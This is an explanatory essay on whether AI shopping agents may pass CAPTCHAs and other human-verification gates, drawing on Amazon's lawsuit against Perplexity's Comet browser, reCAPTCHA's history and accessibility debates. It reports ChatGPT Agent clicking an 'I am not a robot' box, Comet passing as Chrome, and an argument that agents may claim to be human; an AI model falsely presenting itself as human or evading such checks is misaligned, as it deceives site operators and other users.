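# Should AI agents acting for real people be let through CAPTCHAs and other gates meant for humans?

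## What human-verification gates protect, and how AI agents reach them

Many websites check that visitors are human before letting them open an account, post a comment or pay for something. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate websites and other software for a user, now run into these checks on ordinary errands. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes for under $100. The agent finds the shoes and goes to pay, and the shop's page shows a box labelled "I am not a robot". The user is a real person who wants the shoes and will pay for them, but the agent about to click the box is software.

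OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies promise agents that will do anything from booking a dinner table to buying new shoes, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Some retailers accept shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November.

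A human-verification gate is any check that a website uses to admit people and stop automated visitors, such as a puzzle, a checkbox or a hidden score. An agent's principal is the person it acts for. A delegated agent is an AI agent carrying out a task that a real, identifiable person has asked for and is entitled to do. This definition covers the shoe-buying agent but not a program working through a list of stolen passwords.

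### From distorted letters to hidden scores

The problem these gates address is much older than AI agents. In November 1999, a technology news site ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. It recorded voters' IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) to stop anyone from voting twice, but students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times. Students at MIT wrote their own program the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school got fewer than 1,000.

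Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and IBM named the defence CAPTCHA, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, whereas a CAPTCHA uses a computer as the judge. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, gave the first formal definition: an automated test that people can pass and current programs cannot, built so that any program that reliably passes it could be used to solve an open problem in AI. "Public" meant that the test should work even against an attacker who has read its code.

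The word "current" meant that any such test would work only for a limited time. At about the same time, the researchers Malik and Mori wrote a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-text CAPTCHA more than 80% of the time. The inventors welcomed this because they saw a broken CAPTCHA as progress in AI, though website owners may not have welcomed it. By 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich had an image-recognition model that solved Google's picture puzzles every time, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*.

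Websites now use three kinds of gate, often in combination: puzzles, invisible scores, and checks of the browser or the whole visit. In a puzzle, the visitor types distorted letters, picks out photos with traffic lights, or transcribes a garbled sound clip. In Google's latest puzzle, the visitor scans a QR code. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents this as a way to involve a human when a visit looks fraudulent, and so make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile.

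Google's reCAPTCHA moved from puzzles to invisible scores. *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) introduced the checkbox, explaining that it would be easier simply to ask users whether they were robots. Google already weighed many signals besides the click, and about half of users got through with a single click, according to *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018). The 2018 version dropped the question and instead runs in the background, scoring each interaction from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a good interaction). Google's guide for site owners, *reCAPTCHA v3*, gives 0.5 as a default threshold and recommends following a low score with a further step, such as an email check at login, rather than an outright block.

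Other gates examine the browser and follow the visit from page to page. Every request reveals an IP address and usually carries a user-agent string, a line of text in which the browser or program identifies itself. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, began collecting much more than this in July 2026 with a product called Precursor. According to Elmore and Wolters in *Introducing Precursor*, it inserts a script into a site's pages that records pointer movements, the rhythm of typing (though not the keys) and whether the page is visible, and sends the record to Cloudflare at intervals. Cloudflare's software then compares these streams, checking for instance that keystrokes come only when a text field is active. The record builds up over the whole visit, so a bot cannot clear it by reloading the page. Cloudflare tracks the whole visit because bots can already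 pass individual CAPTCHAs, but consistent human behaviour over a long visit is harder to fake.

The change from checkboxes to hidden scores matters for any argument about honesty. Anyone who clicks a checkbox affirms the statement beside it, but a hidden score involves no question, so an agent can get past one without asserting anything beyond its user-agent string.

### Four harms that automation makes cheap

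The guide to reCAPTCHA v3 suggests using it to filter scrapers on a home page, stop password attacks at login, hold back risky comments on a social site, and put real sales ahead of bots in a shop. These uses address the four harms that come up most in the dispute over agents.

Spam is unwanted messages, comments or reviews posted in bulk. Bots once signed up for thousands of free email accounts every minute. Because the accounts are free, a sender makes money even if hardly anybody responds.

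Scalping is buying scarce goods, such as tickets, in bulk to resell at a higher price. A program can detect when a sale opens and complete many purchases while an ordinary customer is still typing an address.

Scraping is collecting a website's content automatically, usually in large amounts. The collector pays almost nothing for each page, while the site pays to serve it and may not gain a reader who could see an advertisement or buy something.

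Account fraud covers breaking into other people's accounts and opening false ones. Thieves load stolen usernames and passwords into a program that tries them on one login page after another. Each attempt costs almost nothing, so they can profit even if very few succeed.

All four involve repetition, and a gate works by making each repetition take time. A half-minute puzzle is a short delay for a shopper making one purchase, but solving 100,000 of them would take one person nearly five weeks without sleep. That work can be hired out, though, and by 2010 services that hire people to solve CAPTCHAs were charging as little as a dollar per thousand. Gates also have a lot of automation to slow down. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reported that bots make about 57% of all web requests by Cloudflare's count.

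Site owners have other reasons for detecting automation besides these four. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists several, including managing load that nobody intends as an attack, limiting advertising fraud, and stopping automated actions "on a user's behalf", which is exactly what a delegated agent performs. Yet the same article finds no meaningful difference between an AI assistant booking concert tickets and a person booking them, and argues that sites should care more about what a visitor does than whether the visitor is human. Three months later Cloudflare launched Precursor, which it says is meant to distinguish human traffic from "automated or agentic" traffic. The two positions are compatible, since Cloudflare also calls detecting automation critical, but they show that the purpose of a gate has become unsettled even for a company that sells them.

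### How an agent gets to the box

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in AI model that can read pages, click and type for the user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on a technical blog whose author used to work at Mozilla, describes the machinery, taking as its example Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Applied to the shoes, it works roughly like this:

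1. The user types the request into a chat panel. The harness, the part of the browser that connects the model to web pages, sends the request to the vendor's servers, where the model runs.
2. The model replies with a command, such as an instruction to open the shop's search page. The browser on the user's machine fetches that page from the shop, as it would on any other visit.
3. The harness sends what is on the page back to the model.
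4. The model chooses the next action, perhaps a click on a shoe size, and the harness makes the click on the user's machine. Page, reply and click then follow one another until the payment page appears.
5. The "I am not a robot" box arrives as one more item on the page. If the model's reply is to click it, the browser clicks it.

Every request to the shop comes from the user's own machine, never from the vendor's servers. If the user has let the agent share the normal browsing session, the request also carries the user's login and cookies (small pieces of data that let a site recognize a returning browser). The vendor doesn't need to see the user's passwords. Comet also sends the same user-agent string as Google's Chrome, which is one of Amazon's complaints in its lawsuit against Perplexity. Vivaldi, another browser built on Chrome's open-source code, mostly does the same, because sites often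 treat unfamiliar browsers badly. So of the things a gate might measure, the address, account and cookies are the user's, and the agent supplies little beyond the movement and timing of the clicks.

The third step is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text or images in a page to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the shop's page as a single stream of text and does not reliably keep them apart.

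Other agents run entirely on a company's computers. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, worked in an isolated environment with its own virtual operating system and browser, according to the technology site ITC.ua. A shop visited by such an agent sees a connection from the company's machines and a browser with none of the user's cookies, unless the user has logged in there. The company can also sign the agent's requests cryptographically so that a site can confirm where they came from. Cloudflare says OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already do this for requests from their platforms. The signature identifies the company but not the person the agent acts for. Assistants that run on a user's own device raise a different problem, because identifying the device more or less identifies its owner, and most people expect to browse without giving their names.

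ChatGPT Agent got past a check meant for humans even though it runs on a company's machines. The technology site Futurism reported that, soon after the agent's release, a Reddit user posted screenshots of it clicking an "I am not a robot" button while narrating its work, apparently on a site that converts links. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) classed the episode as a hazard because nobody had yet been harmed.

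The distinction between the two designs isn't fixed. Educated Guesswork points out that a vendor could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's machine, so that no outside server would help choose the clicks. A vendor could also send commands through the user's browser that are unrelated to the user's request. The machine a click comes from is therefore weak evidence of who chose it.

### Three questions in one dispute

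People who argue over the shoe purchase often treat three separate questions as one. One is whether the user authorized the agent. Here the user did, unlike someone whose password was stolen.

A customer's permission does not give an agent the site's authorization, so the same agent could be let in by one site and blocked by another. According to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), American Express told customers in November 2026 that an agent signing in with their credentials might no longer be able to connect, while Walmart welcomes agents on its site. Sites can also block agents without their owners having decided to. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that detection software sometimes mistakes agents for scrapers. The Next Web reported that from 15 September, new sites on Cloudflare would by default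 block bots acting in real time for a person from pages with advertisements.

Whether a site allows agents is separate from whether it knows that a visitor is software. A shop may mistake an agent for a person whether it welcomes agents or forbids them. It can learn that a visitor is an agent if the agent declares itself, or infer this from signals such as pointer movements. An agent can have its user's permission without the shop allowing agents or knowing that the visitor is one.

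The delegated-human argument is that an agent satisfies the purpose of a human-verification gate because it acts for a real person who has authorized it. The honest-answer position is that an agent must tell the site truthfully whether it is automated, whatever its task.

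## The case that an authorized user satisfies the gate

On 4 November 2025, the day Amazon sued it over the Comet browser, Perplexity published a post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation". The post presented Comet as the shopper's authorized representative rather than an intruder, according to JOLT Digest, which a Harvard law journal publishes. When Perplexity appealed the following spring, its lawyers argued in a brief that a Comet user's visit to Amazon is "no more equivalent to Perplexity accessing Amazon" than a Safari user's visit is to Apple accessing it, as quoted by the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026).

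Perplexity was defending itself in court and had no need to lay out every assumption. With the assumptions written in, the argument runs like this:

1. Only the harms that a human-verification gate prevents can justify it.
2. Those harms come from automation that has no accountable person behind it, or that does far more than one person could do by hand.
3. A delegated agent has an accountable person behind it and carries out that person's errand.
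4. A delegated agent therefore satisfies the gate's purpose, and stopping it serves no legitimate end.

In the running-shoe example, the shopper can answer for the order if something goes wrong. Nobody is sending spam, buying up stock or breaking into an account, so the shop loses nothing that the "I am not a robot" box was there to protect.

The weak conclusion one can draw from this is that the shop can't fairly complain if the agent gets in. The strong conclusion is that the agent may let the shop record it as human, by ticking the box if necessary.

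### Which harms count, and whose errand it is

The claim that only harms can justify a gate has large consequences, because websites also use gates to protect their income. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent for a toaster under $100 with wide slots for bagels, at least 1,000 reviews and a rating of 4.7 or higher. An agent with instructions that precise has no use for sponsored products, and Amazon took in $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025 alone. PPC Land reports that Perplexity said in its brief that Amazon wanted its assistant, Comet, to identify itself so that Amazon could block it and make customers look at advertisements. Perplexity also said that Amazon produced no evidence of any customer complaint about Comet.

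The argument works only if lost advertising is not a harm that a site may use a gate to prevent. That seems right for a shop, which still makes its sale and whose customers never owed it their attention. It is harder to accept for a free news site, which gets nothing from a visit except advertising income. Anyone who applies the argument to every gate on the web has to explain why the publisher's income matters less than the reader's convenience.

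Whether the harms come from scale or from the absence of a person is a factual question that has to be examined separately for spam, scalping, scraping and account fraud. Websites can sometimes limit volume directly, which supports the argument. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, says that someone looking for concert tickets may need only three searches a day. A site that caps searches at that level doesn't need to know whether a person or a program is searching. But a cap on each account works only if nobody can open accounts in bulk, and websites use CAPTCHAs partly to prevent that.

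Some of Perplexity's supporters would not accept a limit on scale. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity, repeats a judge's comparison of scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking written notes. On this view, automation is a faster way to do what people may already do, and journalists need it because they can't study a large platform by hand. That is a good reason to protect investigative tools, but it is hard to reconcile with the delegated-human argument, whose proponents concede that automation beyond a person's scale can do harm. A researcher who collects a million pages is an accountable person, but the site still pays to serve those pages.

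In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026), a lawyer, borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Under that law, an agent's authority extends only as far as the purpose for which it was given. Wu therefore asks "whose errand the agent was running". While the agent does what the user asked, it shares the user's permission to be on the site. If the company behind the agent starts using the session for its own commercial projects, that permission no longer covers the agent. Perplexity says that it uses pictures of the user's session only to carry out the task and to find software errors, and deletes them within 30 days. Wu grants that a website never sees the instruction that defines the errand, though it can examine the requests that reach its servers.

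The user behind an agent can also be harder to hold to account than the argument suggests. According to Tech Policy Press, an AI agent has no will of its own in European law, so consent always comes from a person. But the agent's act binds its user only if it falls within the authority the user gave, or if the other side could rely on the agent appearing to have that authority. If an agent orders twelve pairs of shoes instead of one, nobody may have to pay the shop for the other eleven. The user's liability is least certain when the agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's planted instruction.

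A user who sends an agent to buy 400 concert tickets has authorized it as fully as one who sends it to buy one pair of shoes. But under this argument, excessive scale is harmful even when somebody is accountable, so the argument can apply only to errands about as large as the user could have managed by hand.

### The browser as the user's agent

Engineers called web browsers "user agents" long before browsers included language models, because a browser works for the person using it. Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, uses this tradition to defend Comet. In his deliberately exaggerated account, websites want browsers to show pages exactly as designed, advertisements included, while users want to be able to block the advertisements or translate the text. Rescorla sides with the users and quotes a statement of principles from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which says that people who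 browse with assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission". On this view, an AI agent is one more browser feature that websites have to accept. Rescorla argues that if Amazon could dictate which agents its customers use, another site could forbid ad blockers in its terms of use and sue any browser maker that built one in.

Rescorla cites two standards documents in support. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2023) tells designers who face a trade-off to "always put user needs above all". Nottingham (2020) wrote *The Internet is for End Users* on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, a senior committee in internet standards. He says standards should favour end users when their interests conflict with other parties', and he counts people as end users whether they sit at the keyboard or are "represented by software".

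Both documents guide engineers who write standards, and neither sets rules for whom a shop must serve. Nottingham also accepts that an end user may be a seller or a publisher, and asks standards writers to minimize the harm when one group of users wants something that would hurt another. A gate on a ticket sale protects the other fans as well as the box office, so the principle that users come first doesn't settle whether to favour the fan who has an agent or the fans who don't.

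W3C's *User Agents* (October 2026) addresses AI agents more directly, counting generative AI systems that act on websites for a person as user agents, alongside ordinary browsers. W3C says every user agent has duties of protection, honesty and loyalty to its user. Protection includes revealing only necessary data to websites, in line with the user's wishes. Honesty means showing the user what the software did and what happened as a result. W3C names no duty of honesty towards websites.

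A defender of agents could infer from the W3C document that an agent owes the shop no answer, though leaving out that duty doesn't give the agent permission to lie. W3C also describes how software can help its user make a "credible commitment" to a page, which means accepting a restriction in return for a service, such as the copy protection that browsers apply to films. A browser that refuses to copy a film can still be loyal to its user, who might never have been able to watch the film without the restriction. Similarly, an agent could identify itself to a shop that requires this and remain loyal to its user. The document is a note from W3C's architecture group that the consortium's members have not endorsed, so nobody has to follow it.

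The tradition supports the weak conclusion. People have long chosen their own software without asking websites first, and a site that dislikes the choice has usually had to put up with it. An agentic browser fits the tradition less well in one respect, because it reads the page and acts by itself, whereas an ad blocker changes what the user sees and leaves the user to act. Rescorla recognizes that this takes an enormous amount of trust from the user, but the shop also has to trust the agent, which it didn't choose.

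### A person sent on an errand

Executives routinely have personal assistants, but most other people can't afford one. Educated Guesswork suggests that getting nearly the same service for $100 a month would improve a lot of lives. If a human assistant may buy shoes for someone, it is hard at first to see why software may not. McCarthy similarly argues that a user who could log in and buy a toaster personally should be able to save time by letting software do it.

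The comparison holds well for the outcome. A shop that serves an executive's assistant sells the same shoes at the same price, and would have no good reason to object that the executive didn't come in person.

The comparison with a human assistant works less well as a claim about who may enter. An assistant is a separate person, so the shop can refuse to serve the assistant while still welcoming the employer. Wu recognizes this problem and uses the example of a friend sent to the shop to illustrate the opposing view, that the visitor needs separate permission from the shop. Wu prefers to treat the agent as the user's tool, like a browser. Defenders of Comet use both comparisons, but an agent that evaluates products and decides when to buy is more like the friend than the browser.

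A human assistant also gets tired and can place only so many orders in an afternoon. Gates work because of this limit on repetition, which software can remove.

A human assistant can truthfully tick "I am not a robot", so the comparison doesn't help decide whether an AI agent may tick it. The closest case is an assistant who is asked on the phone whether they are the executive. An assistant who says yes is lying, even with full permission to place the order.

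### Screen readers and the people CAPTCHAs shut out

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and three other organizations in supporting Perplexity's appeal. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), EFF warns that if websites could use hacking law to block software their users choose, they could also forbid password managers and screen readers, which read pages aloud, usually to people who are blind or have poor sight. As a precedent, EFF cites Facebook's 2020 threat to use anti-hacking laws against the small company behind the Friendly Social Browser, simply for offering a tool that changed the experience of visiting Facebook.

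CAPTCHAs often fail disabled people, as W3C explains in its note on them. A screen reader can't read distorted letters in a picture, and a text description would give bots the answer too. Sound versions shut out deaf users, and people who are both deaf and blind can use neither kind. In an early test of Hotmail's sound version, none of the four listeners could make it out, though all of them had good hearing. Arithmetic puzzles exclude people with dyscalculia, and tests based on English words exclude many people who don't read English. W3C concludes that CAPTCHAs with no accessible alternative "fail to properly recognize users with disabilities as human".

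For a time, people regarded Google's checkbox as the most accessible CAPTCHA available. Then it began stopping some of the people it should have admitted. Users who moved around the page by keyboard, as many people with assistive technology do, began to get the old puzzles instead, and some who asked for the sound version got a message that their computer might be sending automated queries. The test could also no longer reliably stop machines. Researchers at the University of Maryland passed the sound version 90% of the time by using Google's own speech recognition.

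The comparison with screen readers is most persuasive when the shopper is blind and the shop shows a picture puzzle. The puzzle wrongly blocks a human customer, and an agent that gets past it corrects that mistake. The shopper may also have good reason not to explain why software is doing the work. W3C reports that people with disabilities are generally reluctant to disclose their disabilities online and usually oppose schemes that would require them to register for different treatment.

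The comparison between agents and screen readers is looser for most users. A screen reader reads the page aloud and the listener decides what to buy, while an agent makes that decision. Screen readers also can't solve picture CAPTCHAs, which is W3C's complaint, so websites' acceptance of them is no precedent for software that can. W3C doesn't think websites should stop checking, and says that even after a login, many sites "still need to know their interacting user is a human individual". It wrote this in 2021 with malicious bots in mind, and might word it differently for an agent shopping for a blind customer. But its remedy was to give people a test that every human can pass, not to let software pass it for them.

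### Getting in and passing for human

For the shoe purchase, the premises are believable enough to support the weak conclusion. The order is small, the shopper is real, and as long as the agent's maker uses the visit only to make the purchase, the shop suffers none of the harms that justify its gate. The shop's owner may dislike the visit but would struggle to identify any loss beyond a few unseen advertisements.

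The strong conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about harm and the conclusion is about what an agent may lead a shop to believe. For example, a 30-year-old who has left her driving licence at home might get into a bar by showing her sister's. The bar checks ages to keep minors out, so it has no reason to object to serving her, but it can still object to her passing off someone else's licence as her own.

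To reach the strong conclusion, a defender of agents could argue that "I am not a robot" really means "there is a genuine customer here", which would make the agent's tick true. This reading is plausible on a site whose operator is only trying to prevent bulk abuse. It won't work where the operator has asked to be told about software, as Amazon has by requiring agents to identify themselves.

Alternatively, the user might be the one who answers, using the agent as a tool. Wu quotes a standard statement of agency law that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and the person using the agent is human.

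therefore I am not a robot, such a user might say. This is the most promising route, but it has a weakness. A user who is making tea while the agent shops hasn't seen the box and doesn't know that anyone asked. It also means giving up the comparison with a human assistant, who answers questions in person.

A defender could instead add the moral premise that a visitor owes a site the truth only about matters relevant to a harm the site may legitimately prevent. This would close the gap in the argument, but people who hold the honest-answer position reject that premise, so the defender would need to argue for it separately.

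Most of Perplexity's defenders don't go this far. McCarthy wants courts to protect "disclosed, user-directed software", but accepts that platforms have a real interest in knowing when an automated system is moving through customers' accounts. EFF and Wu are concerned with liability under hacking law. Wu argues that Comet's disguise as Chrome did not end the user's permission, because it only let Comet continue the user's errands. Even if the visit was authorized, the disguise may still have misled Amazon. Perplexity argues in its brief that no law requires it to send a particular user-agent string. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the appeals court that ruled for Perplexity in August 2026 did so because the user is the one accessing Amazon, with the tool's help.

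Educated Guesswork comes closest to the strong conclusion. Rescorla allows that an agent may claim to be human at a CAPTCHA, and remarks that "that's the whole point of agentic browsing". This is a fair account of why people want these browsers, but a false answer isn't acceptable just because it is useful.

Some gates score visitors in the background without asking them anything. To pass one legitimately, an agent needs only a right not to disclose that it is an AI, provided it doesn't fake human mouse movements to improve its score. The user-agent tradition of telling websites as little as possible offers some support for that right.

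At a checkbox, the agent could hand over to the user. Comet's assistant already needs the user's manual approval before it buys anything, according to PPC Land. The user could tick the "I'm not a robot" box at the same time, and the statement would be true of the person making it, even though software had done the searching. This would suit a sighted shopper who is near the screen, but it wouldn't help a blind shopper faced with a picture puzzle, who has the best claim to let the agent answer.

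## The case that sites are owed a true answer about automation

In the complaint that began its lawsuit against Perplexity, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon says it requires AI agents that enter customers' accounts "to transparently identify themselves". It publishes this rule in its Conditions of Use and says it also told Perplexity directly. Perplexity's Comet browser sent Google Chrome's user-agent string instead, and Amazon says Comet therefore "covertly poses as a human customer".

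The case for giving sites a true answer about automation has four separate grounds, and it doesn't depend on showing that any Comet user harmed Amazon. A site's owner is entitled to decide whom to admit. The owner also bears risks that may change when a customer sends software. Other people on the site may be relying on the gate. And a false statement is still false when it serves a good purpose. Someone could accept any one of these grounds and reject the rest, and they lead to different duties.

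### Consent to a person and consent to software

A shop's owner may set conditions on who comes in, and only visitors who meet them have the owner's permission. If a man gets into a members' club by falsely claiming to be a member, the club hasn't agreed to admit him. Likewise, if a shop's gate is meant to admit people, and software gets through because the gate wrongly classifies it as human, the owner hasn't agreed to the software's visit. The user's permission can't replace the owner's, because the user doesn't own the shop. Amazon claims this kind of authority when it asserts a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers".

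The argument from consent doesn't depend on automation causing harm. A restaurant may require jackets even though a guest without one would do no damage, and by the same reasoning a site may require its visitors to be human. Anyone who thinks owners may run their premises as they like will reject the first step of the delegated-human argument.

Mistakes about a visitor don't always cancel permission. A restaurant critic who books under a false name still has permission to sit down and eat, even if the owner would have taken more trouble over a critic's dinner. A members' club is different because it makes membership a condition of entry, while the restaurant serves anyone who books. So the appeal to consent is strong where a site's owner has made identification a condition of access, as Amazon has, but weak where the owner never decided to exclude agents and left the detection software on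 its default setting.

Owners can also set conditions for selfish reasons. Amazon complains that Comet "degraded" the individualized shopping experience it had spent decades curating. Rescorla replies that this experience includes sponsored products, which many customers would rather not see. Amazon does offer other developers a data feed, but its terms forbid apps that "emulate Amazon’s own shopping app functionality", so customers who want a different shopping interface have no approved way to get one. A customer who dislikes a corner shop's odd door policy can walk to another shop nearby, whereas Amazon's policies affect far more people. This is a reason to be wary of conditions that ban agents or ad blockers, but it is a weaker objection to requiring agents to identify themselves, because a true answer doesn't harm the user unless the site acts on it.

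### Risks that depend on who placed the order

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, New Zealand's ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a set of principles for purchases made through AI agents. The first principle is that all parties should know when an AI agent is helping with a transaction "and on whose behalf they are acting" (quoted in Loosemore, *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, 2026). The banks plan to discuss with policymakers a legal requirement to disclose agents, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

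Retailers worry mostly about who loses money when an agent makes a mistake. Birch (2026) points out in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that, until recently, they could assume a person had placed each order. They only had to check that the person was who they claimed to be and that the card was theirs. An agent using its owner's card can pass both checks and still buy the wrong thing.

Electronic Payments International gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to book a flight to Madrid leaving after 6pm. Suppose the agent books a 5pm flight and the customer demands a refund. The airline received an ordinary booking on a valid card. It never saw the instruction, which payment companies rarely record, so it can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed plans. The customer's bank may then reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback, and leave the airline with the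 loss.

The six banks warn that agents could bring sellers a huge number of chargebacks (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*). They want each purchase to carry a record of what the customer asked for and authorized (PYMNTS, 2026, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*). Nobody has settled who should pay in the meantime. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls liability unresolved and covers who British merchants think would be liable if a customer disputed an agent's £2,000 purchase. In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may expose new gaps in the federal law on electronic payments.

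An invented example shows how a shop could use the information. Suppose each dispute costs the shop $125, agents place one order in ten, and customers dispute 1% of the orders they place by hand and 4% of the orders their agents place. Disputes then cost the shop an average of $1.25 for each order placed by hand and $5 for each agent's order. A shop that can't tell these orders apart sees only the overall average, about $1.63, and has to recover it from all its customers. If it could tell them apart, it might ask agents' users to confirm by email before it ships anything. The shop would also benefit from knowing if the true rates ran the other way, which is possible because an agent that reads the size chart may cause fewer returns than a hurried shopper.

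Agents' share of business is probably still small. The Express Tribune reported that the British retailer John Lewis put searches from AI agents at 2.5% in September, up from 0.3% a year earlier. That figure presumably excludes agents that passed for people.

Advertising raises a similar problem, because many shopping sites charge sellers for each click on their sponsored listings. An agent comparing shoes might open 20 of these listings where a person would open three, and the sellers would pay for all 20. A site that knew which clicks came from agents could charge less for them.

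An opinion article in American Banker cites early online shops as a precedent. They began taking card payments before they had good ways to check who was paying, and the resulting fraud cost the industry billions. The parallel is close for criminals who impersonate or hijack agents, but less so for an honest agent, which acts for the real cardholder.

People don't have a duty to disclose information just because a business wants it to price a risk. A clothes shop would like to know which customers send back half of what they buy, but customers don't have to tell it. The argument needs a further premise, perhaps that people who change a risk for their own convenience should say so if that is easy. This seems fair when shoppers use agents, because the shopper saves time and the shop may pay for the agent's mistakes.

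The banks also have their own interests. They handle the disputes, and they object to agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection, some of which compete with the banks' cards. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that other payment companies were already pressing ahead with purchases by agents when the banks published their principles. The principles are not binding. The first covers only transactions, so it doesn't help a forum or a free news site. Within transactions, it requires more than the honest-answer position does, because someone must tell the shop about the agent even if the shop never asks, and must also say whom the agent serves.

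### Other people on the site

Amazon says it needs agents to identify themselves so it can protect its customers, but the customers it describes as at risk are those who use Comet. A different argument concerns people who have nothing to do with the agent and rely on the gate to keep software out.

Suppose a man has an agent write his messages on a dating site. He meets the conditions of the delegated-human argument: he is a real member with a single account, he has authorized every message, and he writes to no more women than he could have managed by hand. But a woman who replies has spent three evenings talking to software, thinking she was getting to know him. She loses something even though there is no spam or theft. Someone reading a shoe review has a milder version of the same complaint if the reviewer never wore the shoes.

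In a case like this, the agent's user owes the truth to the other members, so the site's owner can't waive the duty alone. If a dating site quietly welcomed agents, nobody could object that the owner hadn't consented, but the site would still mislead members who had joined to meet people.

This argument has little force at a shop's checkout, because other customers don't care whether software bought somebody's running shoes, unless only a few pairs are left.

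Agents that pass for people may also lead sites to impose stricter gates on everyone, as software becomes harder to tell from a person. Disabled users, whom CAPTCHAs already shut out more often, would probably suffer most. Loosemore fears an "arms race" between agents that pretend to be people and services that try to block them, and expects citizens and consumers to lose it. This is a prediction, though the incentives make it plausible. One shopper's agent adds almost nothing to the problem, so the argument applies more to how companies should design agents than to whether any one user did something wrong.

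### A good purpose and a false answer

An agent that ticks "I am not a robot" gives the site a false statement, even if it is buying shoes for a real person who needs them. A defender of agents might answer that visitors owe a site the truth only about things relevant to a harm the site is entitled to prevent.

Suppose a hotel doesn't take dogs, and a guest has a small, silent one in her bag. When the clerk asks, she says she has no dog. The hotel made the rule because of noise and hair, and her dog causes neither. She has still lied, and she has made an exception for quiet dogs that only the hotel had the right to make.

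The owner of a noisy dog would give the same answer. If guests who think themselves harmless say no, and guests who don't care also say no, the clerk learns nothing by asking. A scalper's program will tick the box whatever honest agents do. An agent that admits to being software gives the site better information, because a scalper has no reason to admit it where people get easier treatment. But the site loses that information if honest agents claim to be human whenever they judge their own errands harmless. This is the best reason to hold that a visitor's purpose shouldn't affect the answer.

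An agent that falsely ticks a box to say it is human is lying, even if the site's operators half expect it. A single false tick may mislead them less than it seems to, since operators have long known that programs tick these boxes and so weigh other signals too.

People forgive some false answers. Many would excuse a job applicant who denied being pregnant to an employer who had no business asking. That question intrudes on the applicant's private life, and the employer would probably use the answer to discriminate. A question about software is much less intrusive. A blind shopper might worry that admitting to using an agent would reveal a disability, but the admission reveals less as agents become common. By Meta's count, 10 million people in the United States downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, Birch reports, and most of them are presumably sighted.

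### How browsers came to imitate one another

The main reply to Amazon's complaint about Comet's user-agent string is that browsers have long imitated one another's strings, and for a good reason.

Many sites read the string to decide what to send. Often their code searches for a familiar name, such as "Chrome", and switches off features for any browser whose string lacks it. Mozilla's guide for web developers warns against this practice because it is unreliable and often causes bugs. Makers of new browsers can't correct every site that does this, so they put familiar names in their own strings.

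Chrome's string on a Mac, for example, begins with "Mozilla/5.0", a name now associated with Firefox. It then gives the operating system, followed by "AppleWebKit/537.36", which refers to the engine that draws pages in Apple's Safari, and "(KHTML, like Gecko)". KHTML is the older engine from which Apple developed WebKit, and Gecko is Firefox's engine. "Chrome/149.0.0.0" appears only after these, and the string ends with "Safari/537.36". Rescorla considers this messy but accurate, because a careful reader can find the browser's real name.

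Vivaldi goes further and mostly sends Chrome's string, and Brave does something similar much of the time. Rescorla says such browsers "just flat-out lie", but he has some sympathy for them. Both run on Chromium, Chrome's open-source code, so pages that work in Chrome should also work in them. A site that treats them differently is usually making a mistake, and sending Chrome's string prevents it.

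Comet also runs on Chromium. When its user browses by hand, its user-agent string is no worse than Vivaldi's, since "Chrome" helps site operators judge which pages the browser can display. It is less helpful for judging whether an AI model is choosing the clicks. Vivaldi's string misleads operators about the brand, but they are still right to assume that a person is at the keyboard.

Comet's string may not answer the second question, because a standard Chrome string doesn't indicate whether a human is present, and programs can operate Chrome too. But in some circumstances, leaving something out amounts to a statement. At many airports, travellers who take the green customs channel declare that they have no goods to report, without speaking to anyone. If Amazon has told the makers of agents to identify them, an agent that arrives with an ordinary browser's string similarly implies that it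 isn't an agent.

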